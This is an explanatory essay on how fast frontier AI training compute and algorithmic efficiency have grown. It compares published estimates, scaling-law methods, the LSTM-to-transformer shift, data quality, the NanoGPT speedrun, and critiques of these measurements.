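More likely, developers have trained larger models without publishing the details. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov puts the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *My picture of the present in AI*, also on LessWrong, calculates the same total from hardware, assuming that a company devotes 300 megawatts of its computing capacity to one run. That is enough for about 200,000 H100s, which together perform 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at peak with 8-bit numbers. Running them for three months at 40% utilisation gives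 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Both figures are outsiders' guesses, and the hardware calculation would give half as much if the training used 16-bit numbers. If they are right, the record for training compute has grown between 3.6-fold and 4.4-fold a year since GPT-3, depending on which date in 2026 is used for the run. That is near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval for language models. Growth of fivefold a year from Grok 4 would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026.

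Secrecy makes a slowdown hard to detect. Extrapolating from earlier trends, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The copy of its data lists only three such models: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Either slower scaling or less disclosure could explain the shortfall.

### How long can the growth last?

World output, roughly $120 trillion a year, is the outer limit on spending for a training run. If the cost of the largest run grew 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 1% of world output in late 2031 and exceed all of it less than four years later. At the older rate of 2.4-fold a year, it would reach 1% in 2034.

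Financing would become a problem earlier, because developers or their suppliers must buy the hardware up front, even though they can use it for other work afterwards. GPT-4's hardware cost 20 dollars for each dollar charged to the training run. At that ratio, the hardware for a single run would cost 1% of world output by spring 2029. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, continued growth depends on developers' willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

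Once spending on training grows no faster than the economy, training compute can grow only slightly faster than the amount of computing a dollar buys, which currently rises 1.49-fold a year. A growth model in which training compute keeps growing fivefold a year into the 2030s therefore assumes that AI will take a large and rising share of world investment.

Run length has a separate limit. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argued that a developer who starts a very long run will lose to one who starts later with better chips and algorithms. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date and lasts L years, and that chips and algorithms together improve at a logarithmic rate g. Starting L years early costs the developer a factor of e^(gL) in quality, so what the run achieves is proportional to

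L × e^(−gL),

which is highest at L = 1/g. With Epoch AI's later estimates of threefold yearly progress in algorithms and 1.35-fold in hardware, g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 2022 estimate was 14 to 15 months.

Among top-5 language models, the length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects run length to reach its limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Annual growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers compensated by using more chips.

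Developers would find it hard to make up the difference for long. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If a company's capacity grows at that rate and its runs get 1.4 times longer each year, it must also put a 1.4 times larger share of its chips into its biggest run each year to sustain fivefold growth. Once runs stop getting longer, that share has to double every year. Leading developers can also grow faster than the world's total AI compute for a while by taking capacity from others, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of that total in 2025. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that reallocation within companies could sustain fivefold growth for another one to two years, even as larger clusters take longer to build.

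Power is another constraint. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, and Epoch AI expect a single leading run to need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030, according to T&D World's *EPRI, Epoch AI Joint Report Forecasts Surging Power Demand* (2025). Epoch AI considers more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide plausible by then, so there could be enough electricity for one such run. But 4 gigawatts would not support fivefold annual growth at today's efficiency. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, gets the equivalent of 700,000 H100s from 1.1 gigawatts. At that ratio, a nine-month run on 4 gigawatts at 40% utilisation would reach 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would require 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP by mid-2030, about 65 times as much. Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers might provide a factor of four, if models can train well at that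 precision. The rest would have to come from more efficient chips or more power.

Chips must also exchange data during training, which takes more time as more of them work on one model. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the largest efficient three-month run with present technology at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach this limit in late 2027, though longer runs or faster connections between chips would raise the limit.

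Nesov expects the largest run to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. Compute would grow 3.9-fold a year from 2026 to 2028 and 2.2-fold a year from 2028 to 2031. He also expects training data to run short, so that the 2031 model has only about a fifteenth of the data it could use.

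## How fast do AI algorithms become more efficient?

If growth in training compute slows after 2028, more of the progress in AI will have to come from better methods. Most recent estimates put growth in algorithmic efficiency at between threefold and twentyfold a year. These estimates are far more uncertain than those for training compute. Anson Ho collected the published estimates in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, and their error bars ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

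Algorithmic efficiency, unlike training compute, can be measured only by comparing models. Newer models usually have both better methods and more compute, so the main difficulty is separating the effects of the two.

### Adding time to a scaling law

One approach starts from a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. The average over all the tokens in a text is the model's loss on that text, also called log-perplexity.

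Loss falls in a regular way as models get bigger and train on more data. A widely used scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, since text is never fully predictable. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data.

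Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, added time to this law. They assumed that better methods work like extra parameters and extra data. After t years of progress, N parameters do the work of N × e^(g_N t), and D tokens do the work of D × e^(g_D t). Putting these into the law gives

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α g_N t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β g_D t).

The exponential factors shrink the two error terms over time even when N and D stay the same. The researchers fitted the equation to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, on standard texts from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. If a newer model has a lower loss than its size and data would explain, the exponential factors account for the difference. In most versions, the researchers set E to zero because their data were too noisy to estimate it, which barely changed the result.

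The halving time follows from the two growth rates. Effective parameters double every ln 2 / g_N years and effective data every ln 2 / g_D years. Training compute is about 6ND, so the rates add up, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every

ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years.

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, for example, the compute needed would halve every 8 months. The fitted halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Later writers usually round this factor to three.

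The central estimate is fairly robust. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation, and the ten that best predicted held-out data gave a median of 7.8 months, though with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. They also tested whether the rate of progress changed after a single date, and repeated the test for various dates. Progress looked somewhat faster after every date they tried, but the difference was pronounced only for the start of 2017.

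Extrapolating the trend over many years is riskier. It implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, but the data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. The largest single improvement measured was the transformer, which was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute (3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of average progress. Physical compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023 and accounts for an estimated 60% to 95% of the improvement in models.

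The equation also can't separate better algorithms from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The models used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute in a frontier run, and the experiment left out post-training.

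### Following the cheapest model

The other approach, which doesn't require a scaling law, starts with a benchmark score. A researcher finds the models that have reached that score, keeps only those that used less training compute than every earlier one, and measures how steeply the compute falls with release date.

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured algorithmic efficiency in image recognition. They retrained public models and found that training a model to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold increase each year.

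Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found much faster progress among language models released between 2023 and 2025. It measured ability with an index that averages ten benchmarks, then estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach each of several ability levels fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average using Scher's own weights was about 60-fold.

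Each of these lines is based on only a few models, so a single release can change the slope enormously. At one ability level, the compute needed appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. In a more extreme case from Ho, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar scores and roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year. OpenAI had probably been more efficient than xAI all along, and it obviously didn't make a fivefold improvement in July 2025 alone.

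Critics suspected that Scher's results had the same problem, because Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B had probably used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods. When Scher removed both models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. Comparing models from a single company, Alibaba, also suggests fast progress. Its Qwen3-30B-A3B was released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on benchmarks and used about a tenth of the training compute. This implies a rate of 40-fold a year, though from just one pair of models. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

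Prices give some indirect evidence. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance had fallen five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of algorithmic progress, they looked only at open models, where competition leaves less room for profit margins, and divided out the falling price of hardware, which left a gain of about threefold a year. This measures the efficiency of inference, which can improve at a different rate from training efficiency.

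### One scale for many benchmarks

Benchmarks become useless for tracking progress once most new models get nearly everything right, often within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(s × (C − D)),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s says how sharply scores rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the benchmark gets 50%. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one link the two, so the method can compare a 2023 model with a 2025 model even if they share no tests.

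Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, a model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to be included. A single number does not fully reflect a model's strengths and weaknesses. Claude models, for instance, scored higher on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and lower on one that involves interpreting images.

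The researchers then used the scale to estimate efficiency. They assumed that ability depends on training compute F as

C = k × ln F + b,

where k is what extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama families, where every model had the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model, and among the most capable ones it rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that gain with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much each year.

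The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family's k of 0.20 gives fourfold progress a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives twentyfold. A lower k means that extra compute raises ability less, so better methods must explain more of the improvement, and matching their gains takes more compute. With only three families of four models each, the paper gives a range of 1-fold to 50-fold. Its alternative estimates are higher. Following the models with the best methods, whatever their ability, gives ninefold a year, and following the model trained with the least compute at each fixed ability level gives about tenfold.

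### The faster rise since reasoning models

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. The rate was 6 points a year before then, and the same for models without reasoning training. In Epoch AI's data, scores for models without reasoning training rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 138 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, while scores for reasoning models rose from 137 for o1-mini to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. An earlier Epoch AI fit had the rate rising from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024.

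ECI points can be roughly converted into compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 ECI points apart, or 0.84 units on the original scale. With a k of 0.168, ten times as much training compute adds about nine points. A rise of 14 points a year corresponds to about 33-fold annual growth in effective compute, and a rise of 6 points to 4.5-fold growth. If training compute accounted for a factor of five in the recent 33-fold growth, algorithms accounted for the other factor of 6.6. These estimates are very approximate because k varies among the Llama families.

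Part of that factor comes from reasoning models using more compute when they answer, rather than from savings in training. The ECI includes their better scores but not their higher running costs, so an economist who uses it to measure algorithmic efficiency would overstate how cheaply firms can use the new abilities.

The acceleration may also be a one-time step that companies took at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread of notes begun in 2024, looks at each company's best models separately. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't make a similar jump in pace until late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, and the industry's underlying rate of progress did not accelerate a second time.

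### Why the estimates differ

The table lists the main estimates. The estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) comes from a statistical model and, like most of the others, mainly reflects pre-training.

| Estimate | Data and period | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image classifiers matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | None given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss of over 200 language models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.8–6.3 (95%); 1.5–64 with updated data |
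| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Language models, mostly pre-training | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Prices of running open models, adjusted for hardware | 3 | None given |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Many benchmarks on one scale, models up to 2025 | 6 | 1–50, across model families |
| Scher, for MIRI | Least compute at fixed ability, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) | 2–200 (80%), around an overall guess of 20 |
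| Ho's best guess, for Epoch AI (2026) | Judgement from all the evidence, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

Some of the gap comes from measuring different things. Scher measures catch-up, the rate of decline in the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability. Frontier progress is how much more capable the best model becomes for a given amount of compute. Catch-up is likely to be faster, because followers know the ability is achievable and can often learn how others achieved it. A growth model needs the catch-up rate to predict how cheap existing automation will become, and the frontier rate to predict which tasks machines can take over next.

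Distillation widens the difference. DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Counting only the small model's compute makes this look like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency. Ho and Denain's team left out models they knew to be distilled. Scher included them, which makes sense for measuring catch-up, since developers can use existing models to train new ones.

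Post-training is another reason the recent estimates are higher. The 2024 study excluded it, and developers have since put much more effort into it. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about tenfold in efficiency on science and mathematics benchmarks. Outsiders can't measure a yearly rate well because developers publish little about how much compute they use for post-training.

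Developers also tune models to do well on popular benchmarks. If scores rise faster than usefulness, any estimate of efficiency gains based on benchmarks will be too high. Ho suspects the effect is modest because some of the improvement carries over to other tasks, but he has no estimate of how large the effect is.

The most serious objection concerns differences between companies. Ho assumed in an earlier paper that all companies had equally good methods at any given date. If companies with better methods also train larger models, a statistical fit would attribute some of the gains from those methods to compute and underestimate progress in algorithms. If companies with weaker methods use extra compute to keep up, the fit would overestimate it. Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than Ho's estimate, which Ho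 calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Dividing the logarithm of threefold growth by nine gives only 1.13-fold growth a year, well below the 1.49-fold improvement in AI chips per dollar.

He still thinks that several-fold progress is likely, because different methods and individual comparisons support it. He uses the relationship between compute and scores on the MMLU knowledge test, among GPT models without reasoning training, to estimate how far gpt-oss-20b improved on GPT-3, and gets two- to fivefold a year. His guess of tenfold is higher because he tries to include all of post-training.

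That seems a reasonable summary of the evidence for recent years, but it is a weak basis for forecasting decades ahead. If efficiency grows threefold a year, it improves by a factor of 59,000 in ten years. If it grows tenfold a year, the factor is ten billion. Both assumptions are defensible, yet the gap between their results is larger than the increase in training compute from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The estimates also treat efficiency as improving with time alone, although some methods save more compute in larger training runs.

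### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained. OpenAI tested each model on the same text from the company's own code, which the models hadn't trained on. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards.

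GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

Most of the improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate and takes about one year at the new rate.

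This is more surprising given the scaling law, which predicts that if effective compute grows at a constant rate, loss will fall more slowly each year as it approaches the floor, E. For loss to fall seven times as fast under the same law and at about the same distance from the floor, the logarithm of effective compute must grow seven times as fast. If a company's effective compute had been doubling every year, it would now have to grow 128-fold (2⁷) a year.

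But the record doesn't show how much of that came from algorithms, because effective compute also includes physical compute. Raschka says he would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. A company that kept its pre-training runs at about the same size for years, then trained a much larger model, would see a sudden drop in loss without any new discovery.

The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years before it fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. The company may therefore have applied two years of improvements at once, together with compute it had not previously been able to use well, in which case its average rate of progress over the whole period could be quite ordinary. This explanation fits the timing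 of the break, and gw considers it the best so far but doesn't claim to have proved it.

The losses before 2026 are also a poor guide to how fast AI improved overall. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, mainly through post-training. Kaplan (2026), who published a similar record for Anthropic, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Epoch AI's current list puts the scores slightly closer, at 129 and 147. At nine points for each tenfold increase in compute, even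 this 18-point gap is equivalent to about a hundredfold increase.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much open models, which anyone can download, improve for reasons other than lower loss. He used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model. Among models with equal loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. About half of the improvement therefore came from something other than lower loss, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The split may be different at the companies with the strongest models.

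The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, so loss per token is not comparable across that change without a correction. The test set was small and consisted of code, which newer models train on more heavily, so the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. Ivanov found that measuring loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other texts made little difference to his own results, which makes the choice of code less worrying. But the compute figures are still missing, and without them the 2026 data cannot show whether algorithmic efficiency has started to grow faster.

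## Would algorithms improve as fast without more compute?

Algorithms would probably improve more slowly without more compute, judging by the methods that researchers have tested. Some of the most important methods are scale-dependent, meaning that they save a larger factor of compute in larger training runs. With these methods, measured efficiency rises whenever compute rises, even if nobody invents anything new. Effective compute leaves out this link because it treats training compute and algorithmic efficiency as independent.

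### Two scaling curves

The best-studied case is the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was a standard design for language models before 2017. It processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer compares all the tokens in a passage at once. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to each:

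transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

L is the loss, C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of compute can remove. The transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows.

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute that the transformer saves. If a transformer uses C FLOP, an LSTM with the same loss needs more by a factor of

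(39.7 / 86.2)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.388.

With the fitted exponents, the saving grows 2.4-fold each time compute grows tenfold. If the exponents were equal, the saving would not depend on C, and effective compute would be a product of two separate trends.

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Times as much compute an LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁶ | 15 |
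| 10¹⁸ | 91 |
| 10²⁰ | 540 |
| 10²² | 3,200 |

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the last three rows are extrapolations. The coefficients come from the paper's November 2026 revision, whose formula gives the transformer a 6.2-fold advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 23-fold advantage at 3 × 10¹⁶. The first version, a year earlier, gave 6.3-fold and 26-fold, according to Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI.

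If everyone already used transformers, nobody improved them, and training compute grew fivefold a year, the compute saving relative to an LSTM would still grow 1.87-fold a year (5^0.388). A researcher would record progress of 87% a year when measuring against LSTMs, but none when measuring against last year's transformer. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models, transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. If compute grows as it has historically, the efficiency of these models grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

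### What the experiments found

The researchers wanted to explain the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency up to 2023 that Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time implies. They began with ablations, in which they took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

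Most changes made little difference. The largest compute saving, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the numbers before each layer of the network instead of after it. A newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) gave a 1.67-fold saving, a newer way of representing word order gave 1.44-fold, and a different function inside each layer gave 1.17-fold. Schedules for the size of the adjustments made a difference of less than 5%.

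The savings also overlap. Multiplying the separate results for four of the newer parts predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but replacing all four with older parts at once changed efficiency by only 1.33-fold. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold (6.3-fold in the first version). The researchers suspect that an old part performs worse in a modern model than in its original design, so each ablation would overstate the newer part's contribution.

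At this scale, all the changes tested improved efficiency less than tenfold in total. Including other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts (2-fold), better datasets (3-fold) and better ways of dividing text into tokens (1.6-fold) raises the total to 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Researchers trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and compared how fast their losses fell. A transformer built with parts from 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. The large change in slope came from replacing the LSTM with a transformer.

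The other scale-dependent innovation was a correction to how developers divide training compute (C) between model size and data. OpenAI researchers had advised in 2020 that parameters should grow as C^0.73 and training tokens only as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found in 2022 that the two should grow at similar rates. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, this "Chinchilla rebalancing" makes little difference at 10²⁰ FLOP but reduces the compute needed 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18-fold at 10²⁴.

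Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for 2023, the gains are 352-fold from switching from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7-fold from rebalancing and 2.6-fold from everything else. Together they come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the total and rebalancing for 16%. The remaining gap to 22,000-fold is a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, innovations missing from the paper or errors in the exponents.

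### Why the published totals differ

Earlier discussions of the paper give a much larger total. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, puts it at 21,400-fold by 2025. The assumed compute was close to 10²³ FLOP by then, but that would add only about a factor of two on the revised curves. Most of the difference must therefore come from changes to the estimates.

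If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, which is half of 21,400-fold on a logarithmic scale. Forethought counts from 2017 and gets doubling times of about 13 months for the 155-fold gain and 7 months for the 21,400-fold gain. Gundlach himself spreads the 155-fold gain over 2012–2023, which gives 1.58-fold a year and a doubling time of 18 months. The longer period seems more appropriate because the baseline is an LSTM from 2012, but holding compute fixed halves the growth rate over either period.

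Smaller training runs gain even less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that ten years of algorithmic progress brought only about a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law at one doubling every two years. This contradicts the usual view that algorithms improve much faster than hardware. But an H100 at peak speed performs 10¹⁶ operations in ten seconds, and no commercial model is trained with anywhere near so little compute. The 20-fold figure also appears to exclude at least some of the gains from data and tokens, since the total that includes them is already 76-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP. Counting those gains would put software ahead of Moore's law even at this scale.

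### How far to trust the curves

Ho's main objection in his Epoch AI essay is that the estimate extends the LSTM curve across five orders of magnitude. The revised paper shows how much this matters. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The two scale-dependent innovations still account for most of the gain throughout that range. LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning, which the researchers lacked the resources to do at every size.

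Results from 2017 provide a rough check at larger scales. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares the original transformers with rival translation systems. A transformer that took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train did at least as well as a rival that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a 23-fold saving. For a larger transformer, trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the saving was 52-fold. Both savings are well below what the fitted curves predict, although the rivals were not LSTMs like the one in the experiments. But the saving grew with scale at about the predicted rate, rising 2.2-fold for a sevenfold increase in compute, compared with a predicted 2.1-fold.

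Sanderson and colleagues call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm until compute is high. They tested examples of both on two sizes of nanoGPT, a small open language model. The compute-independent advances together reduced the compute needed by up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and had about no net effect on the larger one. The researchers conclude that AI would keep improving under a freeze on hardware, but without many of its biggest advances.

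Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold saving, whereas Sanderson and colleagues classify it as compute-dependent and estimate a sevenfold saving. Forethought cites two other studies in which the saving grows with compute, one reaching sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. If the saving does grow with compute, progress has depended on compute even more than Gundlach and colleagues found.

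### The case for better data

The switch from LSTMs can't explain the fast progress that researchers measure on recent benchmarks, because the leading models they compare, both older and newer, are transformers. Ho makes a similar point about GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. His best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two designs do not look that different.

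Beren Millidge thinks most of the progress came from data, according to Ho's summary of his argument for Epoch AI. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now filter heavily, pay experts to write examples, and use larger models to generate text aimed at the tasks they care about. Such synthetic text can greatly reduce the compute needed, as distillation does. Ho finds the argument persuasive but incomplete, because some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress.

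Patel and Han provide the most direct evidence, since they found that the efficiency gain from newer data was about three times the gain from newer training recipes. The product of the two gains, 44-fold, overstates their combined effect, as with Gundlach's ablations. A direct comparison of the oldest recipe and data with the newest showed that efficiency grew 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

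They also doubt that the result holds for large models. Data quality matters more for a small model, which has little capacity, than for a large one, which can absorb mediocre text and still benefit from the volume. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but did harm at high enough compute. Newer recipes may matter more at the frontier than in this experiment, because many of them keep very large runs from failing, which doesn't help Patel and Han's small models. Most of the datasets they tested are selections from the same web crawl, and developers can't improve a fixed stock of text indefinitely by selecting from it.

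Scale-dependent innovations may better explain the older estimates of algorithmic progress, which are based on loss, while data and post-training may better explain the newer ones, which are based on benchmarks. Ho and colleagues derived their eight-month halving time from loss on standard texts, and better training data lowers that loss only slightly. By contrast, benchmark scores rise when training data resembles the test questions.

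Post-training might depend on scale too, but nobody has published a curve showing how. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, or there is nothing to reward, and Forethought notes that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. But the leading models after GPT-4 improved greatly with little extra training compute. Ho thinks better data explains this kind of recent progress more easily than scale-dependent innovations do.

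### Racing to train a small model

Competitions to train a fixed model as fast as possible show how algorithms improve when compute and data stay the same. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, contestants train a model with about 124 million parameters on eight H100s until it reaches a target loss on a standard collection of web text. They publish every record with its code and timings.

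*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates from these records that the compute needed to train a model like GPT-2 fell 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. Nearly all of the time saved since 2024 came from doing fewer operations. Running the same operations faster accounted for only about a 1.1-fold speedup.

The speedrun result is very close to the 1.58-fold annual gain implied by the 155-fold total at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the agreement is partly coincidental because the 155-fold total includes the switch to transformers, while the speedrun starts with a transformer. From 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the laboratory experiments imply a total gain of 2.85-fold and the speedrun figures imply 6.77-fold. Gundlach suspects that some of the contestants' techniques work only for this benchmark or this size of model, and that his own team also missed some innovations.

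The speedrun gains are similar for models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and if anything slightly larger for the smaller ones, so ordinary refinements don't seem to depend much on scale. Adding a rough tenfold gain from better data and better use of it raises the estimated rate to about 2.2-fold a year.

### Byrnes's critique and the replies

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that the usual estimates of algorithmic progress, threefold or fourfold a year, are misleading. Apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, he thinks core learning algorithms have improved by probably less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Another estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months. He says this is mostly an artefact, because the main equation behind it keeps the scaling exponents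 fixed over time, which makes the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM look like a steady stream of new inventions.

Byrnes also suspects double counting in Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about fourfold a year. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips and falls to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. Its engineers then restore utilisation to 60%. If the company reports this as a 1.5-fold gain from software and also counts all the new chips as growth in compute, it counts the same improvement twice.

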